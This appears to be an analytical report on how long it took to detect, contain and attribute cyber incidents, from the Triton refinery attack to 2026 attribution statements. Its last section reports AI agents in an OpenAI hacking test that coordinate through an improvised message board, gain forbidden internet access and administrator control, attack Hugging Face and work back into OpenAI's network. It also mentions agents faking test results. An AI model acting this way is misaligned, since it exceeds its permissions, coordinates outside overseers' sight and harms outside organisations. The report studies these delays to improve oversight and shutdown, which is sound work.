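Idaho National Laboratory reports that the intruders were in the company's office network by May 2017 and dates the first specific traces of them to around 23 May. On 2 June one safety controller shut down and halted the refinery. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) reports that Gutmanis placed the shutdown on a Saturday evening, so the date may be slightly wrong, since 2 June 2017 was a Friday.

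The company turned to Schneider Electric, the French firm that makes the controllers. Gutmanis said that Schneider checked the equipment and its logs, blamed a mechanical failure and declared the controller fit for use. Schneider told Dark Reading that its staff did not review the controllers at the plant. It said the plant removed the processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, where Schneider found nothing wrong with them. Disconnecting the processors from power had already cleared their memory, so nobody could tell whether an attack had caused the shutdown.

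These accounts differ on who was to blame and on what the plant knew when it restarted. A mechanical fault would have given the plant a reason to think the problem was solved, but if Schneider found no fault, the plant restarted without knowing why it had stopped. The clearing of the memory resembles the loss of evidence at the smaller Polish heat and power plant.

The refinery restarted after seven days. Gutmanis said the intruders then had another two months in the network "unimpeded".

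### The shutdown in August and the investigation

At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, the safety system stopped the plant again, and this time six controllers shut down. Dark Reading dates the event to 7 August, and CyberScoop's *Trisis has the security world spooked, stumped and searching for answers* puts it in late August, during business hours. Late August can't be right if E&E News is correct that a Saudi financial news outlet reported the outage "solved" on 14 August.

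Idaho National Laboratory puts the losses at ten days of production and $938,000 in revenue. The revenue figure seems very low for a complete shutdown, because a company with annual sales of more than $9 billion takes in about $1 million an hour. E&E News reports that only part of the complex went offline, which would explain some of the difference.

Saudi Aramco, the national oil company, owned 37.5% of Petro Rabigh and sent a team that included Gutmanis. At first nobody could rule out sabotage by an employee. The team then found the files now known as Triton, along with other malware. By mid-August, the intruders had realised that someone had spotted them, and they were deleting traces of their work.

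On 29 August an Aramco employee uploaded parts of Triton to a public scanning service, where outsiders overlooked them for weeks, much as they had overlooked Stuxnet 0.5 and fast16. In early September the plant hired Mandiant, then part of the security firm FireEye. Dragos discovered the malware independently in mid-November and warned its customers and the US government, but its policy was never to be the first to publicize such a threat.

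On 14 December, FireEye disclosed the attack and Dragos published its own report. Fortune's *Hackers Successfully Shut Down Some ‘Critical Infrastructure’* (2017) reported that FireEye and Schneider would not name the victim, its industry or its location. The June shutdown was not public until Gutmanis described it at a conference in January 2019.

### How long each step took

The disclosure delay in this table is the time from a shutdown until the public heard about it.

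| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay, shortest | First specific traces (about 23 May 2017) | June shutdown | About 10 days |
| Detection delay, longest claim | Access in 2014 | June shutdown | At least 2 years 5 months |
| Recognition delay, to a suspected attack | June shutdown | August shutdown or soon after | At least 63 days |
| Recognition delay, to malware in hand | June shutdown | Upload on 29 August | At most 88 days |
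| Recognition delay, to a full understanding | June shutdown | November 2017 | 5 to 6 months |
| Disclosure delay, August shutdown | 4 August 2017 | 14 December 2017 | 132 days |
| Disclosure delay, June shutdown | 2 June 2017 | January 2019 | About 19 months |

The detection delay is the least certain figure. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, told Dark Reading that the attackers had been in the company's network since 2014. Jeffries and colleagues cite Mandiant as saying that the attackers spent at least a year in the office network before reaching the safety system. But CERT-EU's *New TRITON attack* (2019), a memo from the European Union's computer emergency team, links a stay of almost a year to a different facility that the same group entered, so Jeffries and colleagues may have confused the two victims. It is safest to treat the ten-day figure as a minimum.

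The recognition delay is better established. People took between 63 and 88 days to recognize the attack. At most 25 of those days came after the August shutdown, so most of the delay fell in the two months when staff at the plant thought they had nothing left to investigate.

There is no public containment time. US prosecutors allege that the intruders returned to the office network several weeks after the August shutdown and looked for records of how the refinery had responded, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. By then the refinery was making fuel and chemicals again, although the company's investigators did not trust its emergency shutdown system. WaterISAC, an American security group for water utilities, quotes Gutmanis as saying of the period after the restart that "we couldn’t rely on the integrity of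 the safety systems".

### Why the screens gave no warning

Engineers on duty on 4 August noticed nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. Idaho National Laboratory mentions an alarm, but it concerned the safety equipment itself. The controllers stopped the plant because an internal check found that the programs in their redundant processors did not match, not because they had measured a dangerous temperature or pressure.

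This helps to explain the mistake in June. An engineer investigating an emergency shutdown expects to find something too hot or under too much pressure. If everything else is normal and only one controller has tripped, a faulty controller is a reasonable guess. It was a much worse guess in August, when six controllers shut down together.

Gutmanis said that the company's antivirus software had also flagged a hacking tool. Idaho National Laboratory lists 41 signs that preceded the August shutdown and judges that staff had a better chance of noticing 14 of them. It estimates that staff could have understood the attack in less than ten days if they had followed up on those 14. The estimate was made in hindsight and doesn't account for the harmless oddities that staff would also have had to check. According to the public accounts, nobody found the intruders until the safety system had stopped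 the plant for the second time.

### What the attackers intended

Investigators mostly agree that the attackers did not mean to shut down the refinery. FireEye's researchers, quoted by TechTarget, reasoned that the attackers had easier ways to cause a shutdown but repeatedly tried to make working changes to the safety controllers, which suggested that they wanted more than a shutdown.

FireEye had "moderate confidence" that the attackers were developing the ability to cause physical damage, according to the law firm Wiley's *Cyber Attack Highlights Risks to Industrial Control Systems*, but that does not mean they had decided to use it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* goes further and says the conspirators designed Triton to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal, so that they could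 damage the refinery and injure people nearby. The department notes that an indictment is only an allegation.

Disabling a safety system leads to an explosion only if something also makes the process dangerous. CISA thought someone had very likely developed another component to attack the control system at the same time, but nobody had publicly revealed one by 2019. Investigators believed that the intruders could reach Petro Rabigh's control system, so the intruders may have planned to attack it manually.

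Other explanations also fit. People familiar with the case told E&E News that the attackers meant to keep their access and wait for the right moment. Gutmanis thought the plant might have been a testing ground. In its 2017 report, Dragos considered tampering with safety systems generally more likely to shut a plant down than to damage it, because causing damage requires detailed knowledge of the particular plant.

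The attackers' repeated attempts are strong evidence that they wanted to be able to defeat the safety system. But the claim that they had decided to destroy this refinery rests on inference and on allegations that prosecutors have not had to prove.

### Whether luck or design prevented a disaster

Gutmanis said the company "got lucky". An MIT Technology Review article reposted by InfoSec News similarly says a flaw in the attackers' code gave them away before they could do any harm. But a source close to the investigation told CyberScoop that the safety systems "worked as they were intended to". Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Nozomi Networks* reports research by the security firm Nozomi which found that the attack could have succeeded, but it also says the safety system behaved as it should by shutting the plant down.

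Discovery on 4 August required both the attackers' mistake and a system that stopped when it detected an error. If the controllers had logged the error and kept running, the refinery would have lost no production in August, and the intruders would probably have stayed hidden for longer. Without the mistake, the same controllers would have had no mismatch to detect and would have kept running.

Luck played a part, because the plant could not count on the attackers making an error. But the safety system stopped the plant both times their changes went wrong, so the outcome was not a single coincidence. The system's checks seem to have been meant mainly for accidents. Dragos explains the voting between processors as protection against a temporary hardware fault. The design caught these attackers because their mistake set off the same checks as a malfunction would.

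Both claims also overstate what happened. Even without luck, a disaster might not have followed, because the attackers would still have had to make the process dangerous and get past any other protections, such as pressure relief valves. Outsiders don't know how well those protections would have worked at Petro Rabigh. The controllers did respond to an internal error as designed, but the process was not in a dangerous state on either date, so the safety system never had to respond to a real hazard. Nobody has shown publicly that the altered controllers would have stopped the refinery in a real emergency.

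### What the case shows about shutdown mechanisms

In June, the safety system automatically began shutting down the refinery within minutes of the attackers' changes, according to the indictment. Nobody had to detect the intruders, work out what they wanted or decide that stopping was worth the lost production. Maersk's managers had to make that last kind of decision during NotPetya.

People then took more than two months to find out why the plant had stopped. The controllers could halt the process but could not identify the cause, which was still present when the plant restarted. The company had a week after the June shutdown to find the intruders, but spent it on the wrong problem.

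Stopping on every error also has drawbacks. Dragos points out that doubt about a safety system's reliability can be enough to reduce or halt a plant's operations while staff investigate. Frequent false alarms give managers a reason to restart quickly or accept the first plausible explanation.

The attackers could reach the shutdown system itself. Jeffries and colleagues blame the plant for not properly separating the safety network and for leaving the controllers open to changes. Someone who broke into the office network could eventually reach both the ordinary controls and the system meant to overrule them. Having a shutdown system was not enough, which also bears on the assumption that people could switch off an AI.

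### Official advice since 2017

CISA's 2019 report recommends keeping attackers from reaching safety systems, because the controllers' own security features are not an effective defence. The report applies this advice to every manufacturer's equipment and also advises owners to plan for the possibility that their safety system is compromised.

Jeffries and colleagues gave more specific advice in 2022, although it is MITRE's and not official policy. They recommend separating the safety system from the control system, and the control system from the office network. Staff should lock the controllers against changes during normal operation and set an alarm that sounds when someone unlocks them. Operators should learn to consider an attack as a possible cause when they investigate a fault. If the safety system isn't fully working, people may have to watch the process and trigger an emergency shutdown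 by hand. The study also recommends physical protections, including relief valves and barriers that contain hazardous material, which would still work if an attacker controlled every computer.

The newest guidance covers vital industrial systems more generally. In January 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners published *Secure connectivity for operational technology*, whose principles include limiting the effects of a break-in and preparing a plan to isolate equipment. On 28 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a guide to isolation, written with CISA and other agencies.

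According to WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, the July guide tells operators to map every connection to their vital systems, build physical separation, test a plan for isolating those systems in stages, and be able to keep working in isolation for an extended period. CISA says these measures can contain attacks in progress, and recommends them because state-backed groups are increasingly gaining access to infrastructure in advance of attacks.

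Isolating Petro Rabigh's safety controllers in June 2017 could have blocked the intruders' route back to them. But the company thought it had a faulty controller, so it saw no reason to isolate them. The July guide partly addresses this problem by recommending isolation during periods of increased threat as well as during known incidents. Permanently separating the safety system, which CISA and MITRE had already recommended, would have made the attack harder even if nobody suspected it.

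## How long it took to name those responsible

Investigators obtained the Triton malware within three months of the refinery's first shutdown. A security firm publicly tied the attack to a Russian institute more than a year later, and American prosecutors did not announce a charge until March 2022. These dates mark different kinds of attribution, which need different evidence.

### Four ways of naming a culprit

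Security firms compare the software and servers used in an attack with those from earlier ones. When several intrusions look like the work of the same people, a firm gives the set a name, such as Sandworm or Lazarus Group. Firms can match a new attack to earlier ones within days because they already hold the older samples. But a match does not show who employs the group. In the discussion of Schneier's *NSA Links WannaCry to North Korea*, one sceptic suggested that hired hackers who had once worked for North Korea might have reused their tools for a private scheme.

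Intelligence agencies can sometimes identify those responsible because they can intercept messages and recruit informants. Their conclusions may first become public through a leak to a journalist. Readers of the leak cannot check the evidence, but they learn that an agency held that view by a certain date.

A formal government statement can rest on the same secret evidence. No court reviews the statement, so each government decides how sure it needs to be before making one. It also has to decide that speaking is worthwhile.

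A criminal charge needs a named person and evidence that prosecutors can show in court. In the United States, they must first establish probable cause, a much lower standard than for a conviction. Gathering the evidence still takes time. For the WannaCry charge, the FBI used roughly 100 search warrants and sent about 85 formal requests for evidence to other countries. Courts can also seal a charge, keeping it secret in case the accused travels somewhere police can arrest them. The people charged over the attacks below were thought to be in Russia or North Korea, so trials are unlikely.

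### The dates

The table gives times in days from the disruption, except for Stuxnet, where the time is from VirusBlokAda's report. The GRU is Russia's military intelligence service, and the FSB is its domestic security service, which also spies abroad.

| Attack | Step | Date | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (17 June 2010) | Detailed press account blames the US and Israel | 1 June 2012 | 715 |
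| | Official acknowledgement | None | – |
| Ukraine's grid (23 December 2015) | Ukraine's security service blames Russia | 28 December 2015 | 5 |
| | The firm iSight Partners names Sandworm | 7 January 2016 | 15 |
| | UK statement blames the GRU | 20 February 2020 | 1,520 |
| | US charges against GRU officers | 19 October 2020 | 1,762 |
| WannaCry (12 May 2017) | Researchers report code shared with Lazarus Group | 15 May 2017 | 3 |
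| | Symantec calls a Lazarus link highly likely | 22 May 2017 | 10 |
| | Press reports a secret US assessment | 14 June 2017 | 33 |
| | UK minister blames North Korea in an interview | 27 October 2017 | 168 |
| | Formal US and UK statements | 19 December 2017 | 221 |
| | US charge against a North Korean programmer | 6 September 2018 | 482 |
| NotPetya (27 June 2017) | The firm ESET links it to earlier attacks on Ukraine | 30 June 2017 | 3 |
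| | Ukraine's security service blames Russia | 1 July 2017 | 4 |
| | Press reports a secret CIA assessment | 12 January 2018 | 199 |
| | Formal UK and US statements | 15 February 2018 | 233 |
| | US charges against GRU officers | 19 October 2020 | 1,210 |
| Triton (4 August 2017) | FireEye links the intrusion to a Russian state institute | 23 October 2018 | 445 |
| | US sanctions on the institute | 23 October 2020 | 1,176 |
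| | US charge against an employee of the institute | 24 March 2022 | 1,693 |
| Winter Olympics (9 February 2018) | Press reports that US intelligence blames the GRU | 24 February 2018 | 15 |
| | US charges and a UK statement | 19 October 2020 | 983 |
| Poland (29 December 2025) | Polish minister blames Russia | By 14 January 2026 | 16 |
| | ESET names Sandworm | 23 January 2026 | 25 |
| | CERT Polska points to a group linked to the FSB | 30 January 2026 | 32 |
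| | UK and EU statements blame the FSB | 13 July 2026 | 196 |

Charges are dated to the day they became public. A grand jury had approved the Triton indictment in June 2021, about nine months before prosecutors unsealed it. Counting Triton from the June 2017 shutdown instead of the August one would add 63 days to each of its figures.

Stuxnet's makers have never officially confirmed their role, more than sixteen years after the worm became public. The *New York Times* reported in January 2011 that it appeared to be an American and Israeli project, and gave a much fuller account in June 2012. The US government investigated the leak, and in 2016 a retired general, James Cartwright, pleaded guilty to lying to the investigators, but the government still did not acknowledge the operation. An attacking government has little reason to name itself, and Iran could accuse the United States and Israel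 but could not make either confirm it.

### Why a government may know before it speaks

WannaCry is the clearest example of the delay between a government's private conclusion and its public one. In early June 2017, the US National Security Agency circulated an internal assessment that pointed with "moderate confidence" to North Korea's spy agency, according to a *Washington Post* story carried by the Concord Monitor (2017). Two days after the story first appeared, The Washington Times (2017) repeated a BBC report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had also linked the worm to Lazarus Group. Both governments therefore had a suspect at least six months before their formal statements.

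Confidence that North Korea was behind WannaCry grew during 2017. BBC's *NSA links Wannacry worm to North Korea* reported in June that Symantec agreed with the NSA's assessment but other security firms disputed it. In December, Reuters' *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017) quoted an unnamed US official who claimed a "very high level of confidence". Part of the delay may have come from the search for better evidence.

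When a reporter asked whether the US had been slow to name those responsible, Tom Bossert, then President Trump's homeland security adviser, said that a wrong accusation would have done more harm to the country's reputation and security than a quick one would have done good (White House, 2017). Officials had compared the attack with North Korean tools, methods and servers they already knew. Bossert said the hardest questions were who was at the keyboard and on whose behalf they were acting. He could not share some of the evidence.

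Secrecy is another reason to wait, because a detailed accusation can show the accused how a spy agency identified them. Britain's security minister, Ben Wallace, blamed North Korea for WannaCry in a radio interview on 27 October, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. Silicon UK's *Britain Blames North Korea For WannaCry Attack, Says Security Minister* quotes him as saying he was "as sure as possible" but could not discuss the detailed intelligence. The formal British statement, the UK government's *Foreign Office Minister condemns North Korean actor for WannaCry attacks* (2017), came 53 days later and used the more cautious phrase "highly likely", so growing certainty is a poor explanation for the delay.

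Coordination with allies is a better explanation for the delay. Bossert said that Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan had seen the American analysis and joined in the accusation. The Australian Government's *Attributing the ‘WannaCry’ ramsomware to North Korea* (2017), published a day later, cites advice from Australian agencies and talks with allies. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, a British minister called the National Cyber Security Centre "instrumental" in the American attribution. The six governments therefore did not all reach their conclusions independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears.

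### False clues at the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, a cyberattack disrupted the Wi-Fi, the official website and ticket printing during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Staff restored most services by the next morning. Over the following days, security firms found that the malware resembled tools associated with North Korea, China and Russia, and could not agree on a culprit.

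The attackers had planted some of those resemblances. On 24 February the *Washington Post* reported that US intelligence officials blamed the GRU and believed it had tried to make the attack look North Korean. On 8 March, 27 days after the ceremony, Kaspersky published evidence that the strongest technical evidence against North Korea's Lazarus Group was forged. This did not establish who was responsible.

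Britain said the attackers had posed as both North Korean and Chinese hackers. The false clues probably delayed outside researchers by several weeks. They explain little of the 983 days that passed before the US charged GRU officers and Britain blamed the GRU, because American officials had reportedly identified the GRU by day 15.

Even a few weeks' delay in naming those responsible could have mattered. Relations between North and South Korea were improving, and their athletes had marched into the stadium together. A hasty accusation against the North could have damaged those relations. Fast attribution is only useful if it is correct, and the first technical matches in this case pointed to the wrong country.

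### The disagreement over Poland

Polish politicians blamed Russia before anyone had published technical evidence. Euromaidan Press' *Russia nearly shut down Poland’s power grid in December cyberattack, minister confirms* (2026) reported the digital minister's accusation on 14 January, 16 days after the attack. Prime Minister Donald Tusk followed the next day. The Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026) quotes him as saying that "everything indicates" groups directly linked to the Russian services had prepared the attacks. He is more cautious in other accounts of the press conference. RBC-Ukraine quotes him as saying there is "no hard evidence", and *Reasons to believe Russia behind cyberattack on Polish power system, PM says* (Erling, Florkiewicz and Wlodarczak-Semczuk, 2026) quotes him as not wanting to speculate.

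Security firms then named a different Russian group from the one governments eventually blamed. On 23 January the Slovak firm ESET (2026) attributed the attack with "medium confidence" to Sandworm, which Western governments identify as a GRU unit. Dragos, which was helping with the response, attributed it with moderate confidence to a group it calls ELECTRUM, which overlaps with Sandworm. A week after ESET's announcement, CERT Polska instead blamed a group known as Static Tundra and Berserk Bear, among other names. The FBI had tied that group to the FSB's Centre 16 in August 2025, according to GDN Online.

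The two sides gave most weight to different evidence. ESET relied mainly on the data-destroying software, which resembled software used against Ukrainian organisations and was distributed in a similar way. Sandworm also had a record of attacking energy companies and of spying on Polish ones, and ESET knew of no other group that had recently used such software in the EU. But ESET acknowledged that Sandworm had usually tried to hide its role in Poland.

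CERT Polska examined the same software and found the similarities too general to show who was responsible. One of the destructive programs gave no clues to its origin, because it had no distinctive features and a language model had probably written most of it. CERT Polska gave more weight to the hacked servers and routers the attackers had worked through, which largely matched a network that Cisco and the FBI had already described. This theory had a weakness too, since nobody had publicly tied the group behind that network to a destructive attack before.

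Both attributions could be partly right. ESET attributed only the destructive software to Sandworm and had not seen how the attackers first got in. It suggested that another group might have prepared the attack, and had confirmed a similar handover in Ukraine in 2025. But CERT Polska found that the attackers used the FSB-linked servers in both the break-in and the destructive stage, so a simple handover doesn't fit the evidence very well. CERT Polska could not determine whether Sandworm had taken any part. *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attacks, records both attributions.

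On 13 July, 196 days after the attack, Britain and the EU blamed Centre 16. Britain treats several other names as equivalent to Centre 16, including those CERT Polska had used, according to the Scottish politics magazine Holyrood. *Cyber / Russia*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), accuses the centre of sabotaging Polish heat and power plants. Neither the British nor the EU statement gives its evidence or addresses the Sandworm theory. The FSB attribution looks better supported, because CERT Polska examined more of the operation than ESET did, but outsiders can't tell whether Britain and the EU had more evidence. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* notes that, the month before, Vladimir Putin had called European allegations of sabotage and cyberattacks baseless.

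A formal statement can also get other details wrong. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says the attack could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people. That number appears to come from the large heat and power plant, where Polish officials had warned about a loss of heating. CERT Polska had concluded that losing the wind and solar sites would not have destabilised the grid.

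Governments named the FSB before the public had a full account of the attack. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), which describes the attack on the smaller heat and power plant, appeared 26 days after the July statements. Officials probably knew about this plant much earlier, since the Polish government mentioned two heat and power plants in its January announcement.

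### Whether attribution is getting faster

In the table, the time to a formal allied statement ranges from 196 days for Poland to 1,520 days for Ukraine's grid. Almost all of the improvement had happened by 2017, the year of WannaCry, whose figure is only 25 days longer than Poland's.

Attribution was much quicker in a 2022 case. On 24 February, as Russia invaded Ukraine, an attack on the satellite company Viasat cut off internet users in Ukraine and remote access to thousands of German wind turbines. The EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia on 10 May, 75 days later. That February, the US and Britain had taken only three days to blame the GRU for flooding Ukrainian banks' websites with traffic. The Polish case was more recent but took longer than either, which suggests that speed does not depend mainly on improving methods.

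Private firms have not clearly become faster at naming those responsible either. They named a group 15 days after the Ukrainian blackout in 2015 and 25 days after the Polish attack. ESET took three days to attribute NotPetya, while FireEye took 445 days to attribute Triton, whose makers had left less earlier work to compare it with. Mandiant publicly blamed Sandworm for the October 2022 outage in Ukraine about 13 months afterwards. These comparisons leave out unsolved attacks. Because the slowest recent cases are still open, attribution in recent years looks faster than it was.

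Language models could make some of this work harder. If more attackers use software with no recognisable style, as those in the Polish case apparently did, investigators will lose a kind of evidence that helped them name suspects within days in 2017. They could still use other evidence, such as servers, intercepted messages and informants, and AI may help them search it faster, so the overall effect is uncertain.

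### Whether politics sets the date

The evidence for political timing is strongest where governments named those responsible for several attacks at once. On 19 October 2020 the US charged the same GRU officers over Ukraine's blackouts, NotPetya and the Winter Olympics, among other attacks. The waits ranged from 983 to 1,762 days, and the evidence for each attack is very unlikely to have become sufficient on the same day. But prosecutors may have chosen the timing so they could bring one large case against one unit, rather than for diplomatic reasons.

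The statements of July 2026 followed a similar pattern. France blamed Centre 16 for the attack on Poland and for intrusions going back to 2014. The French foreign ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* describes the EU's accusation as made on behalf of all 27 member states. Agreement among that many governments takes time, however good the evidence is. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) also welcomes a NATO statement issued the same day.

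Leaks allow a rough estimate of how long governments waited after reaching a conclusion. The time between the first press report of an American intelligence assessment and the formal accusation was 34 days for NotPetya, 188 for WannaCry and 968 for the attack on the Winter Olympics. The real waits were longer, because the agencies reached their conclusions before journalists heard of them. The CIA reportedly had "high confidence" about NotPetya by November 2017, three months before the White House made its accusation.

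But the objection goes too far if it treats evidence as irrelevant. American confidence about who was behind WannaCry rose between June and December. A government that relied on the technical work published by 24 January to attribute the Polish incident would probably have named the wrong Russian service. Better evidence makes an early statement safer, but once a government has that evidence, politics largely determines how soon it speaks. Politics can also make attribution faster. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within five days in both 2015 and 2017, before outside investigators had finished their work. It was right, but an accusation that early partly reflects who the victim's enemies are.

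### What can begin before anyone is named

Most of the work of stopping an attack can start before anyone knows who is responsible. At the White House briefing, Jeanette Manfra of the Department of Homeland Security described the American response to WannaCry. Partners in the Asia-Pacific region first alerted her department to something unusual. By mid-afternoon on 12 May, the major internet providers were on the phone or in her operations room, and by 9 p.m. more than 30 companies had joined the calls. Officials contacted hospitals, checked government systems and issued a public technical alert overnight. They did all this before researchers reported the first link to Lazarus Group, and 221 days before the formal accusation.

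Some measures require only a partial identification of the attacker. In the week before the December 2017 announcement, Facebook and Microsoft shut down accounts used by North Korean hackers and disrupted their operations. The companies had to know which accounts to close, but they did not need evidence that would satisfy a court. Having a suspect can also help defenders guess what might be attacked next. In January 2026, John Hultquist of Google's threat intelligence group said that, given Russia's record, the Polish attack should raise concern about the Winter Olympics, which were due to open the following week.

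Governments need a named culprit to impose sanctions, bring criminal charges or make diplomatic protests. EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) lists coordinated attribution and targeted sanctions among the EU's diplomatic responses to cyberattacks. In July 2026 the EU sanctioned nine people and four organisations, Britain sanctioned 24 people and organisations, and France said it would summon the Russian ambassador. Britain's list includes GRU officers and people accused of spreading propaganda, but not Centre 16. Naming North Korea in 2017 brought little immediate punishment either. Bossert said the US had already used almost every form of pressure available.

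The delay that matters for switching off an attacking AI is the time needed to find the running software, which may be much shorter than the time needed to prove who is to blame. NotPetya's victims could unplug their own computers without knowing who had released the worm. Organisations attacked by an AI system over the internet could also disconnect their computers, but switching off the AI itself would require someone to establish which system it was and where it was running. In 2026 OpenAI had to trace an intrusion back to its own models. A false lead could send people to the wrong company or data centre while the attack continued.

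## How quickly AI agents acting out of bounds were noticed and stopped in 2026

In three cases in the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, without a person directing each one) took unauthorised action against outside organisations. One was the intrusion that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, traced to its own models. The other two came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

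None of the three incidents had a known physical effect, so they are not cyber-physical. All three arose in tests of hacking ability, for which the testers had removed or reduced the usual safeguards. The delays reflect how closely these organisations watched their own tests, and delays in public products could be shorter or longer.

These are also only some of the known cases. The research organisation METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

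### What OpenAI's staff saw before July

The first message between agents dates from 12 May 2026, when an agent in a training run left a note on an internal software service asking other agents for a file its task required. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, so the service became a message board, which OpenAI had not intended. By 26 May, some agents also had internet access they were not supposed to have.

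According to OpenAI's technical report, humans first noticed at around the same time, when an internal team saw some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can attack software. They understood that agents were using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

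Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the service caused an outage. Responders investigated the next day and found signs that someone had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. The tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again.

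The leaders of the July response fixed the faults they knew about. But they did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Staff had seen the message board at least twice by then, in late May and on 27 June. Knowing that agents in separate tests were sharing what they found would have given the leaders more reason to keep the tests stopped.

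OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff let the test continue in June. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym instructs agents to attack software, so a normal test also produces signs of an attack. Staff at the smaller Polish heating plant similarly assumed an ordinary cause when they blamed a contractor for their stopped turbine.

### Why Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents first obtained data from its production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, while looking for material that would help them pass ExploitGym. The intrusion continued until 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, and 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

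Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within three days, but the exact date is uncertain. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected it "earlier this week", which suggests Monday the 13th. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on the 13th, the company would have detected it on Saturday the 11th.

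According to the disclosure, an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual account activity on the company's systems. The next day, staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and that one of OpenAI's server names had come up in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

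In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But according to the technical report a month later, the alert of 19 July was about the agents' later actions against OpenAI itself, which were not part of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore found its link to the attack while investigating something else. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company might have taken longer to find the link, although Hugging Face might eventually have followed up the server name.

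| Start | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First message between agents (12 May) | Staff see some of the activity (about 26 May) | About 14 days |
| Staff see some of the activity (about 26 May) | OpenAI finds the link to Hugging Face (20 July) | About 55 days |
| First known alert (27 June) | OpenAI finds the link (20 July) | 23 days |
| Outage (4 July) | OpenAI finds the link (20 July) | 16 days |
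| Agents regain internet access (8 July) | OpenAI's alert (19 July) | 11 days |
| Agents enter Hugging Face (11 July) | Hugging Face notices (11 to 13 July) | Less than 3 days |
| Agents enter Hugging Face (11 July) | OpenAI finds the link (20 July) | 9 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure (16 July) | OpenAI finds the link (20 July) | 4 days |

For the attack on Hugging Face alone, nine days is the fairest measure of OpenAI's delay. Forlini's figure of a week counts from the end of the attack, and the ten days in Tom's Hardware count from its start to the public announcement. For the agents' behaviour as a whole, the detection delay was about two weeks and the recognition delay was about eight weeks. OpenAI's records also show that an agent wrote a stray file on 20 April. Counting from that date would add 22 days to the detection delay, but nothing suggests that the file was a message or did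 any harm.

People understood parts of the incident before the eight weeks were over. On 5 July responders knew that they were dealing with a break-in, and the on-call staff had known about the message board for a week, but nobody had connected these facts.

Detection was easier for Hugging Face in one respect, because nobody was supposed to be attacking its production systems and hostile commands there were suspicious in themselves. At OpenAI, similar commands came from agents that had been assigned to attack something.

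The two companies were also monitoring different things. Hugging Face used a language model to find related security alerts. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons about its task, but was not running them on these tests. Hugging Face may still have lost some time over the weekend. It said afterwards that it had improved its alerts so that serious ones would reach staff within minutes "any day of the week".

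Hugging Face also used AI agents to work out what had happened. They went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which the company said would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first had refused because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one, so it switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

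Independent evidence covers only part of this history. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct over six days at OpenAI's offices. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to review only 7 to 13 July. The account of what staff saw in May and June, and how they responded, therefore comes from OpenAI. The technical report concedes that early signs "could have" led to a faster response, while the summary OpenAI published the same day says "should have".

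### How long OpenAI took to stop its agents

Hugging Face removed the agents from its systems without knowing whose they were. The agents kept running and spent the following days working their way back into OpenAI's network.

OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster (a group of linked computers). By the next day, nobody at OpenAI could start a new ExploitGym run.

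Shutting down the main model behind the attack took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work using that family of models, and on 25 July it ended training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found one more version, which was getting little use, and shut that down too. Containment therefore took between several hours and ten days, depending on whether it means halting the tests or halting every copy of the model. No outside attacker was resisting the shutdown, and part of the delay came from finding out what was running.

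### Three days at AISI, three months at Anthropic

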